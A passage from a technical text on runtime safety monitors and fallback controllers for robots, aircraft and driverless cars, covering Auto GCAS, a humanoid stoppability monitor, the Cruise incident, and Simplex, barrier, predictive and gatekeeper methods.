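where $a$ is the braking rate and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. At 2 m/s², the robot's firm stop, any stack more than 4.9 times as tall as it is deep falls over, and this one is 5 times as tall. At 1.5 m/s² it stays upright. But the gentler stop from 2 m/s needs a gap of 4.49 metres to an approaching person, and the firm stop needs only 3.62.

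If the person appears at 4 metres, the firm stop keeps the required distance but drops the boxes in front of the person. The gentle stop breaks the requirement because the robot touches the person just before it comes to rest, at less than 0.2 m/s. The gentle stop may well be less harmful, although its robustness value is negative.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A fail-safe system enters a safe state when part of it fails. In a train's air brake, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, perhaps with reduced performance, because it has no safe state it can enter at once. Airliners with electronic flight controls carry several flight computers for this reason.

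The distinction applies to functions more than to whole machines. A car's engine can shut down after a fault, but its steering and brakes have to keep working until the car stops.

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power, and category 2 brings it to rest in the same way but leaves the power on. The standard accepts only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. Because both end with the power off, they work for a wheeled robot whose springs apply the brakes when it loses power, but not for a machine that needs its motors to stay upright.

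### An aircraft that cannot stop

An F-16 was losing more than 900 feet of height per second on average after its student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona on 5 May 2016. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, explains how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System determined when to intervene. The software continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile built from stored elevation data. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain.

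The order of the two movements matters because wings lift an aircraft towards its own upper side, so a hard pull while it is upside down would drive it towards the ground.

The strength of the pull determines how late the system can act. If an aircraft dives at an angle $\gamma$ with a constant speed $v$, and its wings produce $n$ times its weight in lift, it loses a height of

$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

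before it is level. Take a speed of 300 m/s and an angle of 45 degrees, which are round numbers and not the figures for this flight. A pull with $n = 5$ costs about 650 metres, or 2,100 feet. With $n = 3$ it costs 1,250 metres. Every second that passes before the pull begins costs another 210 metres. A gentler recovery would have to start much earlier, and pilots who fly low on purpose would find it taking over all the time.

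The student woke to the instructor calling "recover", was confused for about a second, and then began to pull up. By then the system was already rolling the aircraft upright. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the system's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, the student's pull strengthened the recovery. The aircraft had less than 3,000 feet of height left, which it would have fallen in little more than three seconds at its average rate of descent.

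A pilot who loses consciousness in this way usually can't help so soon. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) gives an average of 12 seconds of incapacity followed by 15 seconds of recovery. The fallback must therefore end in a state that stays safe for about half a minute. An F-16 flying clear of the terrain is in such a state, but it isn't in a minimal risk condition in SAE's sense, because it is still moving and its fuel will run out. The manoeuvre gives the pilot time to recover and take over again. Until then, the software keeps comparing the aircraft's path with the ground in case it starts another dive.

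The recovery must not cause a different collision, such as hitting a hillside while avoiding another aircraft. Thuloweit describes work on combining the ground-avoidance system with one that avoids other aircraft, so that the second system takes account of the terrain.

Older aircraft may lack the means to carry out the best action. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes a similar system for early models of the US Navy's F/A-18. The system first warns the pilot, and if the pilot doesn't respond, it levels the wings and pulls up. The throttles in these aircraft are manual, so the system can use only the flight controls and can't reduce engine power in a dive. This could add a good deal to the height lost, which grows with the square of the speed. The Navy may automate the throttle response in newer models.

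Counts of the pilots and aircraft saved differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The most recent count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). It was given on 2 December 2026, when the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch announced that Israel's F-16s would receive the system.

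Lockheed Martin's page gives the same number, but it still refers to June 2019 as the future, so its count may be out of date. The Aviationist cites a 2022 US Air Force statement that credits the technology with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Thirteen pilots is probably a minimum. Few other runtime monitors have a comparable record of saving specific people who would very likely have died without them.

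### A humanoid that needs power to stay upright

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead use a trained fallback controller to bring the robot to a minimal risk condition, which is a standing posture with both feet on the ground and the arms in a fixed position beside the body.

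They then ask from which states that controller succeeds. Because pushes, contacts and slipping feet make the outcome uncertain, they define stoppability as a probability:

$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr\big(x_T \in S_{\text{end}} \text{ for some } T \le T_{\max},\ \text{and } x_t \in C_A \text{ for all } t \in [0,T] \,\big|\, x_0 = x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the state in which the stop begins, $S_{\text{end}}$ contains the standing postures, and $C_A$ contains the states in which the robot is balanced, within its joint limits and not colliding with anything. $V_{\text{stop}}$ is the probability that the robot reaches one of these postures within the time $T_{\max}$ without failing on the way. A state counts as stoppable if this probability is at least a threshold $\alpha$, so the stoppable states form a probabilistic version of a recoverable set. The monitor is meant to trigger the stop when its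 estimate of $V_{\text{stop}}$ falls below $\alpha$.

Nobody can calculate $V_{\text{stop}}$ exactly for a robot with 29 joints, and testing thousands of stops on the real machine would destroy it. Sun and colleagues therefore recorded a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. They loaded moments from these recordings into a simulator, ran the fallback from each one, and labelled the state safe or unsafe according to the result. They then trained a neural network to predict the label from the state.

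Most of the unsafe states occurred without a loss of balance, typically because the robot's arms or upper body hit something on the way to the fixed posture while its legs stayed still. Sun and colleagues had trained the fallback without any information about the robot's surroundings, so the stop itself created the hazard. The danger was greatest when the robot was picking up or putting down the object.

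Most moments in a recording are easy to classify, so labelling them all wastes simulation time. The training method, called PRISM, starts with three recorded runs and adds three more in each round. It samples densely where the current network makes large errors and sparsely elsewhere. Sun and colleagues compared this with uniform sampling:

| Test | Sampling | Labelled states | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
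|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | targeted | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation | uniform | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulation | uniform | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Real robot | targeted | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Real robot | uniform | 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| Real robot | uniform | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

In simulation, targeted sampling came close to the best result with about 40% fewer labels. This advantage may be less stable than it looks in the table, because the same network recognised only 77.2% of unsafe states four rounds earlier. On the real robot, the network trained with targeted sampling recognised slightly more unsafe states than the one trained on the larger uniform set, but noticeably fewer safe ones. A stricter threshold would have the same effect, so targeted sampling may not have made the network better at telling safe states from unsafe ones.

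The results for the real robot come from five runs that were not used to train the network. About 35% of the training states were unsafe. If the same share applies to the test runs, out of 1,000 states the monitor would correctly flag 332 unsafe ones, miss 21 and wrongly flag 194 safe ones. More than a third of its alarms would be false, and a robot that stopped at every alarm would rarely finish its task.

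The labels for the real robot's recordings also came from simulated stops, so the 94.1% measures agreement with a simulator, given real starting states. The experiment did not test whether the monitor could stop a real robot in time, because Sun and colleagues left connecting the monitor to the robot's switching logic for future work.

They also changed the simulated physics to see whether the monitor still worked. Weaker or stronger motor responses and joint damping made almost no difference, and lower friction made only a small one. High friction reduced the share of unsafe states that the monitor recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%, and increased unsafe states from 30.5% to 36.8% of the total. Out of 1,000 states, the monitor would miss about 93 unsafe ones instead of 34.

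Sun and colleagues attribute this to how the robot stops. On an ordinary floor, its feet slip a little, which absorbs some of the motion. On a very grippy floor, they don't slip, and the robot tips over the edge of its feet. A wheeled robot has the opposite problem because it needs a longer distance to stop on a wet floor. An engineer who carried over the rule from wheeled robots that more grip is safer would test the humanoid under the wrong conditions.

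The threshold needs similar care. Sun and colleagues varied $\alpha$ in simulation, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe states:

| Threshold $\alpha$ | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.38% | 62.05% |
| 0.49 | 98.44% | 78.56% |
| 0.51 | 96.46% | 88.32% |
| 0.53 | 94.05% | 93.58% |
| 0.55 | 89.14% | 96.82% |
| 0.57 | 81.52% | 98.86% |

By the paper's definition, a higher $\alpha$ requires a better chance of success before a state counts as stoppable, so it should make the monitor stricter, but in the table it makes the monitor more lenient. The most likely explanation is that the network in the experiments outputs the chance of failure instead of success. A plot in the paper supports this, because its negative scores mean safe and its positive scores mean unsafe. The accompanying text also gives the highest share of unsafe states recognised as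 99.73%, but the table gives 99.38%.

This looks like a slip in the write-up and doesn't invalidate the experiment. It would still be dangerous for anyone who built the monitor from the definition and set the threshold from the table. An engineer who wanted more caution and raised $\alpha$ from 0.47 to 0.57 would increase the share of unsafe states missed from 0.6% to 18.5%. (Sun and colleagues cite the result at 0.47 when they argue that the monitor meets an industrial integrity level.)

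The thresholds are also unreliable as probabilities, because Sun and colleagues weight the labels to make up for the imbalance between safe and unsafe states. A network trained on unweighted yes-or-no labels learns to output the chance of success, but weighting shifts that output. If unsafe states counted nine times as much as safe ones, a state with a 10% chance of failure would get a score of 50%. Designers therefore have to choose the threshold from test results, which is also what Sun and colleagues suggest.

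When someone presses the emergency button while the humanoid is leaning over the cart, an immediate stop may be the wrong response. Sun and colleagues propose, but have not yet built, a second recovery controller that would return the robot to a state from which it can stop, and then stop it. In the meantime, a designer could have the robot check, before reaching over the cart, whether it can stop.

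### Cars that move, or stop, in the wrong place

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour.

Cruise explained the second movement in its November 2023 recall report to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The car's collision-detection software had classified the impact as a side collision, and it was programmed to respond to side collisions by pulling out of the traffic lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera until the final stop, but that the software neither classified nor tracked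 them as a person.

Pulling over was a reasonable fallback for a minor side collision, because the car could do it and would have ended up at the kerb, out of traffic. It failed the third demand because of a fact the software had missed. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, make a related point about a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The failed grasp could have several causes, such as an outdated position estimate or a late movement, and the robot needs further evidence to tell them apart. Similarly, an impact sensor can register a collision without detecting what is now under the car. The car should stay where it is until that has been established.

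Cruise changed the software in its 950 cars to keep them stationary after a collision like this one. In its defence, the company pointed out that the human driver had struck the woman first and that its own car had braked hard before the impact. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles without the change. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

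Staying put can also harm people when the car blocks a road. By early August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of robotaxis getting in the way of its crews. Later that month, the department reported that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. Cruise disputed this, saying that one of its cars had left the scene promptly and that the ambulance had room to pass the other.

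Also in August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stalled in the city's North Beach district and held up traffic. The cars needed help from Cruise staff, who could not reach them for a while. Cruise blamed a music festival for overloading the mobile network that connected the cars to its staff.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a larger jam when traffic lights went dark and Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo promised an update that would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

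### Ranking the fallbacks

Since no single action suits every situation, designers give a car several fallbacks and an order of preference:

| Action | What it needs | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and continue | sensors, steering, brakes and a usable main controller | nowhere; it only gains time |
| Pull over | steering, brakes, and a clear view of free space at the roadside | out of traffic |
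| Stop in the lane | brakes | at rest, but blocking the lane |

The selection logic can work down this list and take the first action that meets all three demands at that moment. It needs data on which parts still work, how much time is left, what surrounds the car and which event triggered the fallback. If the forward camera has failed on a motorway, slowing down and continuing is no longer acceptable, but the car's remaining sensors may still cover the side well enough for it to reach the hard shoulder. If the steering has failed as well, stopping in the lane is the only option left.

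Every action in the list must also keep the ones below it possible. If a car starts to pull over and a cyclist is in the space it was heading for, the car must still be able to stop. The warehouse robot's slowdown needs extra distance for the same reason.

Which fallback action is safest can depend on the event. After an impact, a car should stay still until someone has established what it hit. If there has been no impact and an ambulance is waiting behind it, the car should clear the lane. Any fixed default would be wrong in one of these cases, so choosing a safe action depends on detecting the event correctly. The event detector is therefore also a safety component, and it may be as hard to verify as the monitored neural network.

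Calling a person should accompany another fallback action rather than serve as a last resort, because the car has to be somewhere safe while it waits. The call also depends on a working radio link and on somebody being free to answer. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. About eight workers are then busy at any time. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, 100 workers are busy. A company that staffs for an ordinary day will then have stationary cars waiting for help when the streets most need to be clear. The calls in San Francisco came together because they had a common cause, and average call rates from normal operation don't predict such surges.

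Designers can also avoid some bad stopping places by controlling where the machine goes. Suppose the warehouse has a fire door whose 3-metre-wide approach must stay clear. If the robot is 1 metre long and drives at 2 m/s, it must travel 4 metres to clear the approach, which takes 2 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres in that time, and the robot then still needs a gap of 3.62 metres to stop. It should therefore enter only if the nearest person ahead is at least 11 metres away, and otherwise wait before the door. This rule adds some time to every trip past the door, but it ensures that a person walking towards the robot at up to 1.6 m/s can't force it to stop in front of the exit.

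## Taking control from the main controller and giving it back

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving towards a rack at 2 m/s, the network outputs a command to hold that speed, and braking at 1 m/s² would be enough for now. A switching monitor discards the network's command and applies the whole fallback action, so the robot brakes at its full 2 m/s². A filtering monitor applies the permitted command closest to the network's, which here is braking at 1 m/s². Filtering is gentler, but the monitor usually has to solve an optimisation problem before every command, whereas switching needs only a yes-or-no decision in each cycle.

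### The Simplex switching rule

Hobbs and colleagues write the Simplex rule as a short algorithm. Let $x$ be the present state, $u_{\text{des}}$ the proposed command, and $F$ the model that gives the state one cycle later. Let $S$ be a set of allowed states that the fallback $u_b$ never leaves once the machine is inside it. The monitor then applies

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{des}}) \in S \\ u_b(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

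The rule tests the state that the command would lead to. Not counting reaction time, the robot needs 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s on the dry floor, and it covers 20 centimetres per cycle. At 1.25 metres from the rack, the monitor lets the network keep the robot at 2 m/s, because the robot will still be 1.05 metres away at the next check. At 1.15 metres, the monitor brakes. A monitor that tested only the present state would let the robot continue from there, and a tenth of a second later the robot would be 5 centimetres too close to stop before the rack.

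The proof that a robot starting in $S$ never leaves it assumes nothing about the network. Suppose the robot is in $S$ at the start of a cycle. If the monitor accepts the command, it has checked that the next state is in $S$. If it rejects the command, the fallback acts instead, and the fallback never leaves $S$ when it starts there. Either way, the next cycle starts in $S$, and the same argument applies again.

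In the second version of the algorithm, $S$ is the recoverable set of the fallback, and the monitor tests the proposed next state by simulating the fallback from there.

The proof assumes that $F$ is exact. Hobbs and colleagues suggest testing against a somewhat smaller set, so that a disturbance that pushes the robot out of the smaller set still leaves it inside the larger one. Ideally, the fallback then returns the robot to the smaller set.

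### Black-Box Simplex: a checked plan in reserve

The Simplex rule requires a verified fallback controller. There is a standard way to build one for machines with linear equations of motion, but no direct method for other machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement. Both controllers can be unverified, and the monitor always keeps a command sequence that it has already checked.

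For the warehouse robot, a sequence might be "hold 2 m/s for one cycle, brake fully for a second, then stand still". It is permanently safe if the robot stays in allowed states while it carries out the commands in order and then repeats the last one for ever. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller builds a complete sequence that begins with that command.
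3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If it is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the stored sequence stays.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the monitor deletes that command from the store.

The safety proof resembles the one for Simplex. The stored command sequence is permanently safe at the start. After the machine carries out the first command, the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the new state, and the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence. A bad fallback controller, or one that crashes, therefore reduces performance but not safety.

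A monitor that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one. The main controller stays in control throughout if three conditions hold: its commands always leave a safe sequence of commands available, the fallback controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

They tested the design on simulated F-16s that fly towards each other from the edge of a circle. The fallback used small neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The networks were designed for pairs of aircraft, so using them for larger groups was a deliberate misuse. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet:

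| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but made the aircraft turn far more than necessary. With fifteen, the monitor kept the aircraft half a foot farther apart than the minimum. That margin is enough in a simulation with an exact model, but a real gust of wind would eliminate it. In another test, with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues handled such model errors by computing reachable sets instead of single paths, which took about 2 milliseconds.

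The aircraft check is slower. The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so checking 30 seconds of flight for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 8 seconds, but the aircraft need a new decision every 2 seconds. Late checks would not endanger them, but if every check were late, the aircraft would keep flying the first stored sequence, in which they all circle. Simulating them in parallel on fifteen processors would cut the time to about half a second.

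The check on the stored sequence is valid only while its assumptions hold. If a person steps out from behind a rack, the robot is carrying out a plan that the monitor checked without accounting for that person.

### Filtering with a barrier function

A barrier filter chooses commands with the help of the barrier condition, which limits how fast the barrier function $h$ may fall. In every cycle it solves

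$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $U$ contains the commands that the motors and brakes can carry out. For many machines the condition is linear in $u$, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that solvers handle quickly and reliably.

For the robot in front of the rack, again with $h = 2bd - v^2$ (distance $d$, speed $v$, braking limit $b$) and $\alpha(h) = h$, the condition on the acceleration $a$ is

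$$a \le \frac{h}{2v} - b$$

With only one command to choose, the quadratic program needs no solver. The filter passes the network's acceleration if it is below this limit, and otherwise applies the limit. At 4 metres and 2 m/s, $h$ is 12 and the network may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². If the network keeps proposing to hold its speed, this is what happens from 3 metres on:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) |
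|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.81 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.22 | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

The robot approaches the rack slowly without touching it and never brakes much harder than 1 m/s². This keeps a tall stack of boxes upright when a firm stop would topple it.

However, the filter starts to slow the robot 3 metres from the rack, whereas a Simplex monitor would not override the network until about 1.2 metres. In each cycle the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition, but the condition itself can be cautious. Hobbs and colleagues simulated switching and filtering on a similar vehicle and also found the filters slightly more conservative, because of $\alpha$. A steeper function, $\alpha(h) = 5h$, delays the slowing until 1.4 metres from the rack but makes the robot brake harder.

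The steeper function also makes the brakes more sensitive to measurement errors. At 2 m/s, a 15-centimetre error in the distance changes the permitted acceleration by 0.75 m/s², compared with 0.15 m/s² for $\alpha(h) = h$.

### Predictive safety filters

For a car at the limit of its grip, finding a suitable $h$ is very hard. A predictive safety filter replaces most of that work with planning. In every cycle it looks for a sequence of commands $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that solves

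$$\min \|u_{\text{des}} - u_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 = x,\;\; x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\;\; x_i \in C_A,\;\; u_i \in U,\;\; x_N \in S_f$$

Here $f$ is the model, $C_A$ the allowed set, and $S_f$ a set of end states where a simple controller can keep the machine indefinitely. Only the first command in the plan has to resemble the proposed one. The later commands are there to ensure that the machine can still reach $S_f$ safely. If such a plan can start with the proposed command, the minimum is zero and the command passes unchanged. The solver works out a new fallback manoeuvre in every cycle, whereas Simplex uses a fixed one.

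If a plan exists now, one also exists in the next cycle, because once the machine has carried out the first command, the remaining commands still lead to $S_f$, where the simple controller can add one more step. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a 1:28-scale car on a track 80 centimetres wide. The filter planned 60 steps ahead, 80 times a second, using a model that included tyre forces. Each plan had to end with the car close to the centre line and roughly parallel to it, so that a simple steering rule could follow the track from there.

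A person first drove the car with a joystick, normally at the start of the lap and then deliberately badly, missing corners and swerving toward the walls. The filter kept the car on the track. Tearle and colleagues then let a neural network drive while it learned to imitate an expert controller. In the first round of training, the network cut corners and the filter intervened repeatedly. A few rounds later, the filter made almost no major interventions.

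The results are persuasive as a demonstration because they come from a small, fast, real car. But they are mostly plots of individual runs, and the car got its position from a motion-capture system, which a car on a road doesn't have. The proof for the end states holds only on stretches of constant curvature. Where a straight meets a bend, Tearle and colleagues rely on their observation that the controller works in practice.

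### Shielding, gatekeeper and backup barrier functions

Three methods fall between a fixed switching rule and free planning, and all start from one prepared fallback. Kim and colleagues restate them in a common notation. A candidate plan follows the main controller for a time $T_S$ and then the fallback for a time $T_B$. The plan is valid if the simulated path stays in the allowed set throughout and finishes in a safe end state.

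Model predictive shielding uses the same rule as simulation-based Simplex, in different notation. It checks a single candidate plan, in which the fallback takes over after one control cycle. If that plan is valid, the main controller keeps control for this cycle; otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

The gatekeeper method uses the same check but tries many switching times, from a long horizon $T_H$ down to zero, and takes the longest one that gives a valid plan. If that time is above zero, the main controller stays in charge. The monitor can store the time and count it down instead of repeating the search in every cycle.

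Backup barrier functions use the fallback to filter the main controller's commands. The monitor simulates the fallback from the present state and requires that no point on the simulated path approach the edge of the allowed set too quickly. The end of the path must not approach the edge of the set of safe end states too quickly either. A quadratic program then finds the command closest to the main controller's that satisfies these conditions. The machine never carries out the fallback, which only defines the safe set.

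Shielding is a special case of gatekeeper. If shielding accepts a state, switching after one cycle gives a valid plan. Gatekeeper tests that switching time among others, so it accepts the state too. The reverse is false, because a later switch may work when switching after one cycle fails. Kim and colleagues also prove a weaker relation to the backup barrier filter. Gatekeeper accepts a state if that filter leaves the main controller's command unchanged there and in all nearby recoverable states.

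The difference between shielding and gatekeeper matters in places where the machine may pass but must not stop. The warehouse robot, for example, must not stand in front of the fire door. Shielding checks whether the robot could drive on for a tenth of a second and then stop. Just before the door, that would leave the robot standing in front of it, so shielding never lets it pass. With gatekeeper, the robot can plan to drive on for two or three seconds and stop beyond the door, which is valid as long as nobody is close enough to get in the way.

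Kim and colleagues call the underlying problem "safety evaluation on backup". The monitor evaluates the main controller by whether the fallback would succeed, even when the main controller would have stayed safe on its own. In one of their simulations, the main controller steers past one side of a round obstacle and the fallback leads to the other side. Shielding and the backup barrier filter reject many positions from which the vehicle could safely have continued.

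Two other simulations measured the effect on a task. In the first, a robot has to get through a narrow hallway along which an obstacle as wide as the hallway keeps passing at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The fallback is to hide in a pocket at the side. In the second, a car drives along a clear lane with another vehicle in the next lane. Its fallback is to move to an empty lane on the far side of that vehicle. The results are averages over five runs:

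| Method | Hallway: main controller in charge | Hallway: goal reached | Highway: main controller in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier functions | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

With the first two methods, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. On the highway, the same methods made the car move out of a clear lane.

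These results favour gatekeeper partly because of how the simulations are set up. To check a plan that begins with ten seconds of the main controller, the monitor has to predict what that controller will do. In the simulations, the main controller was a simple formula. If it were a neural network that steers from camera images, the monitor would have to predict the images as well. The monitor also has to predict where everything else will be, and a person walking at up to 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within a 16-metre stretch after ten seconds. The useful horizon will therefore often be short around people, and Kim and colleagues note that gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding when the horizon is short.

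Gatekeeper's extra freedom also commits the robot for longer. After gatekeeper accepts a three-second plan, the fallback may not work until the three seconds are over, whereas after shielding accepts a command, the fallback will work at the next cycle. If a person runs into the aisle while the robot is passing the fire door, no valid plan may be left. The designer has to decide beforehand what the robot should do then, and stopping in front of the exit is probably the least bad choice.

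### When to give control back

Suppose a fault makes the network steer towards the racks on the left. The fallback steers right for one cycle. The next state is acceptable again, so the monitor returns control to the network, which steers left again. At ten cycles per second, control could switch between the network and the fallback ten times a second.

This flicker, which engineers call chattering, doesn't invalidate the Simplex proof, because the monitor checks every command it accepts. Mehmood and colleagues return control to the main controller as soon as one of its proposals passes the check. In one of their simulations, all twelve robots reached their targets this way, although the monitor rejected ten proposals. But Hobbs and colleagues point out that chattering wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. On a machine with slow brakes, control may switch before either controller's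 command has time to take effect.

A latch on the fallback reduces chattering, because the main controller regains control only when a separate release condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues suggest using a fixed time, a particular state of the machine, or a human operator's decision as the condition. The F-16's ground-avoidance system has such a latch, but the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre at any time. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, so the system does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

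Sources disagree on whether filtering removes chattering. Hobbs and colleagues write that it does, because the filtered command changes smoothly with the state. Jäger and colleagues list chattering as a weakness of barrier filters, since small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off. Practice seems to support the second view, because even a mathematically smooth filter receives measurements that are not smooth. Tearle and colleagues had to penalise rapid changes in their filter's commands, which could otherwise fluctuate at the edge of the track.

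Another remedy is blending, in which the machine carries out a weighted average of both commands, and the fallback's weight grows as the machine approaches the edge of the safe set. Jäger and colleagues object that the two commands can cancel each other out. If the network swerves left around a pillar and the fallback swerves right, the average steers the machine straight into the pillar.

A safe state alone doesn't justify giving control back. If the network's fault persists, the fallback brings the robot back to the middle of the aisle, the monitor returns control, and the network steers it toward the racks again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely if the release condition depends only on the robot's position. One solution is to require a person to reset the robot after, say, three interventions within a minute. When the main controller is a human, such as a pilot or driver, the release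 condition also has to account for whether that person is ready to take control.

### Several fallback controllers

Jäger and colleagues use two fallbacks and give the monitor a separate rule for each kind of handover. Their path-following robot must stay within 1 metre of its path. Both fallbacks use the same path-following method, one at 1 m/s, which can recover from more states, and one at 1.5 m/s, which recovers sooner.

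While the main controller is active, the monitor predicts the state that its command would lead to, checks whether at least one fallback could recover from there, and stores that fallback. If none could, the most recently stored fallback takes over. During the recovery, the monitor may switch only to a fallback with a shorter worst-case recovery time. Since the list of fallbacks is finite and each switch must shorten that time, the monitor can't keep switching between them.

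The main controller gets control back once the robot is well inside a small core region around the path, from which the fallback is certain to converge. This threshold lies much further in than the one for taking control, and the gap between them provides the hysteresis. Jäger and colleagues found that shrinking the core region by a further factor made no systematic difference in simulation. The algorithm as written sends the main controller's first command after a return to the motors unchecked. The risk is small because the cycle lasts only 50 milliseconds and the robot is close to its path, and a designer could easily remove it.

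The rules were tested by making the main controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. In 4,000 simulated runs, using the same equations that were used to certify the fallbacks, the robot never strayed more than 1 metre. Having both fallbacks available gave a modest gain, because the faulty controller could take the robot an average of 44 centimetres off the path before the monitor intervened, compared with 41 centimetres with only the slow fallback and 39 centimetres with only the fast one.

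The real robot was less obliging. These are the violations of the 1-metre limit and the number of interventions on circular paths, added up over three curvatures:

| Prediction time | One fallback | Both fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 19 in 36 | 8 in 12 |
| 0.25 s | 27 in 42 | 9 in 16 |
| 0.5 s | 0 in 86 | 3 in 43 |
| 0.75 s | 0 in 46 | 0 in 24 |

Predicting one cycle ahead was enough in simulation, but on the real robot it led to deviations of up to 11 metres because the certified model left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Looking further ahead compensates for these effects by making the monitor intervene earlier, but Jäger and colleagues found the right value by trial, so the proof no longer covers the result. When the monitor looked half a second ahead, the only violations occurred with both fallbacks in use, when it switched directly to the fast one during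 a recovery. The numbers are small, but each additional handover may be another point where an inaccurate model can cause a violation.

With a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, a neural network then drove the robot over an outdoor course three times. The fallback took over briefly about once per run, and the robot stayed within 41 centimetres of its path.

### Computing time, and cycles without an answer

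Jäger and colleagues do most of the computation in advance. Certifying one fallback took about 100 minutes on a laptop. On the robot, each decision then took 0.028 milliseconds on average. The slowest of about 82,000 decisions took 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the 50-millisecond cycle.

The methods that simulate the fallback during operation take longer. Kim and colleagues report these averages:

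| Method | Hallway (100 ms between checks) | Highway (50 ms between checks) |
|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier functions | 10.3 ms | 27.9 ms |
| Shielding | 1.3 ms | 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper, one plan after another | 10.9 ms | 3.6 ms |
| gatekeeper, plans in parallel | 1.3 ms | 3.0 ms |

The candidate plans don't depend on each other, so a computer can check them all at once, and gatekeeper then takes about as long as shielding. On the highway, gatekeeper was fast even without this, presumably because the longest plan was usually valid and the search ended at the first attempt. Kim and colleagues give no worst-case times, and an average of 27.9 milliseconds out of 50 leaves little room for a slow cycle.

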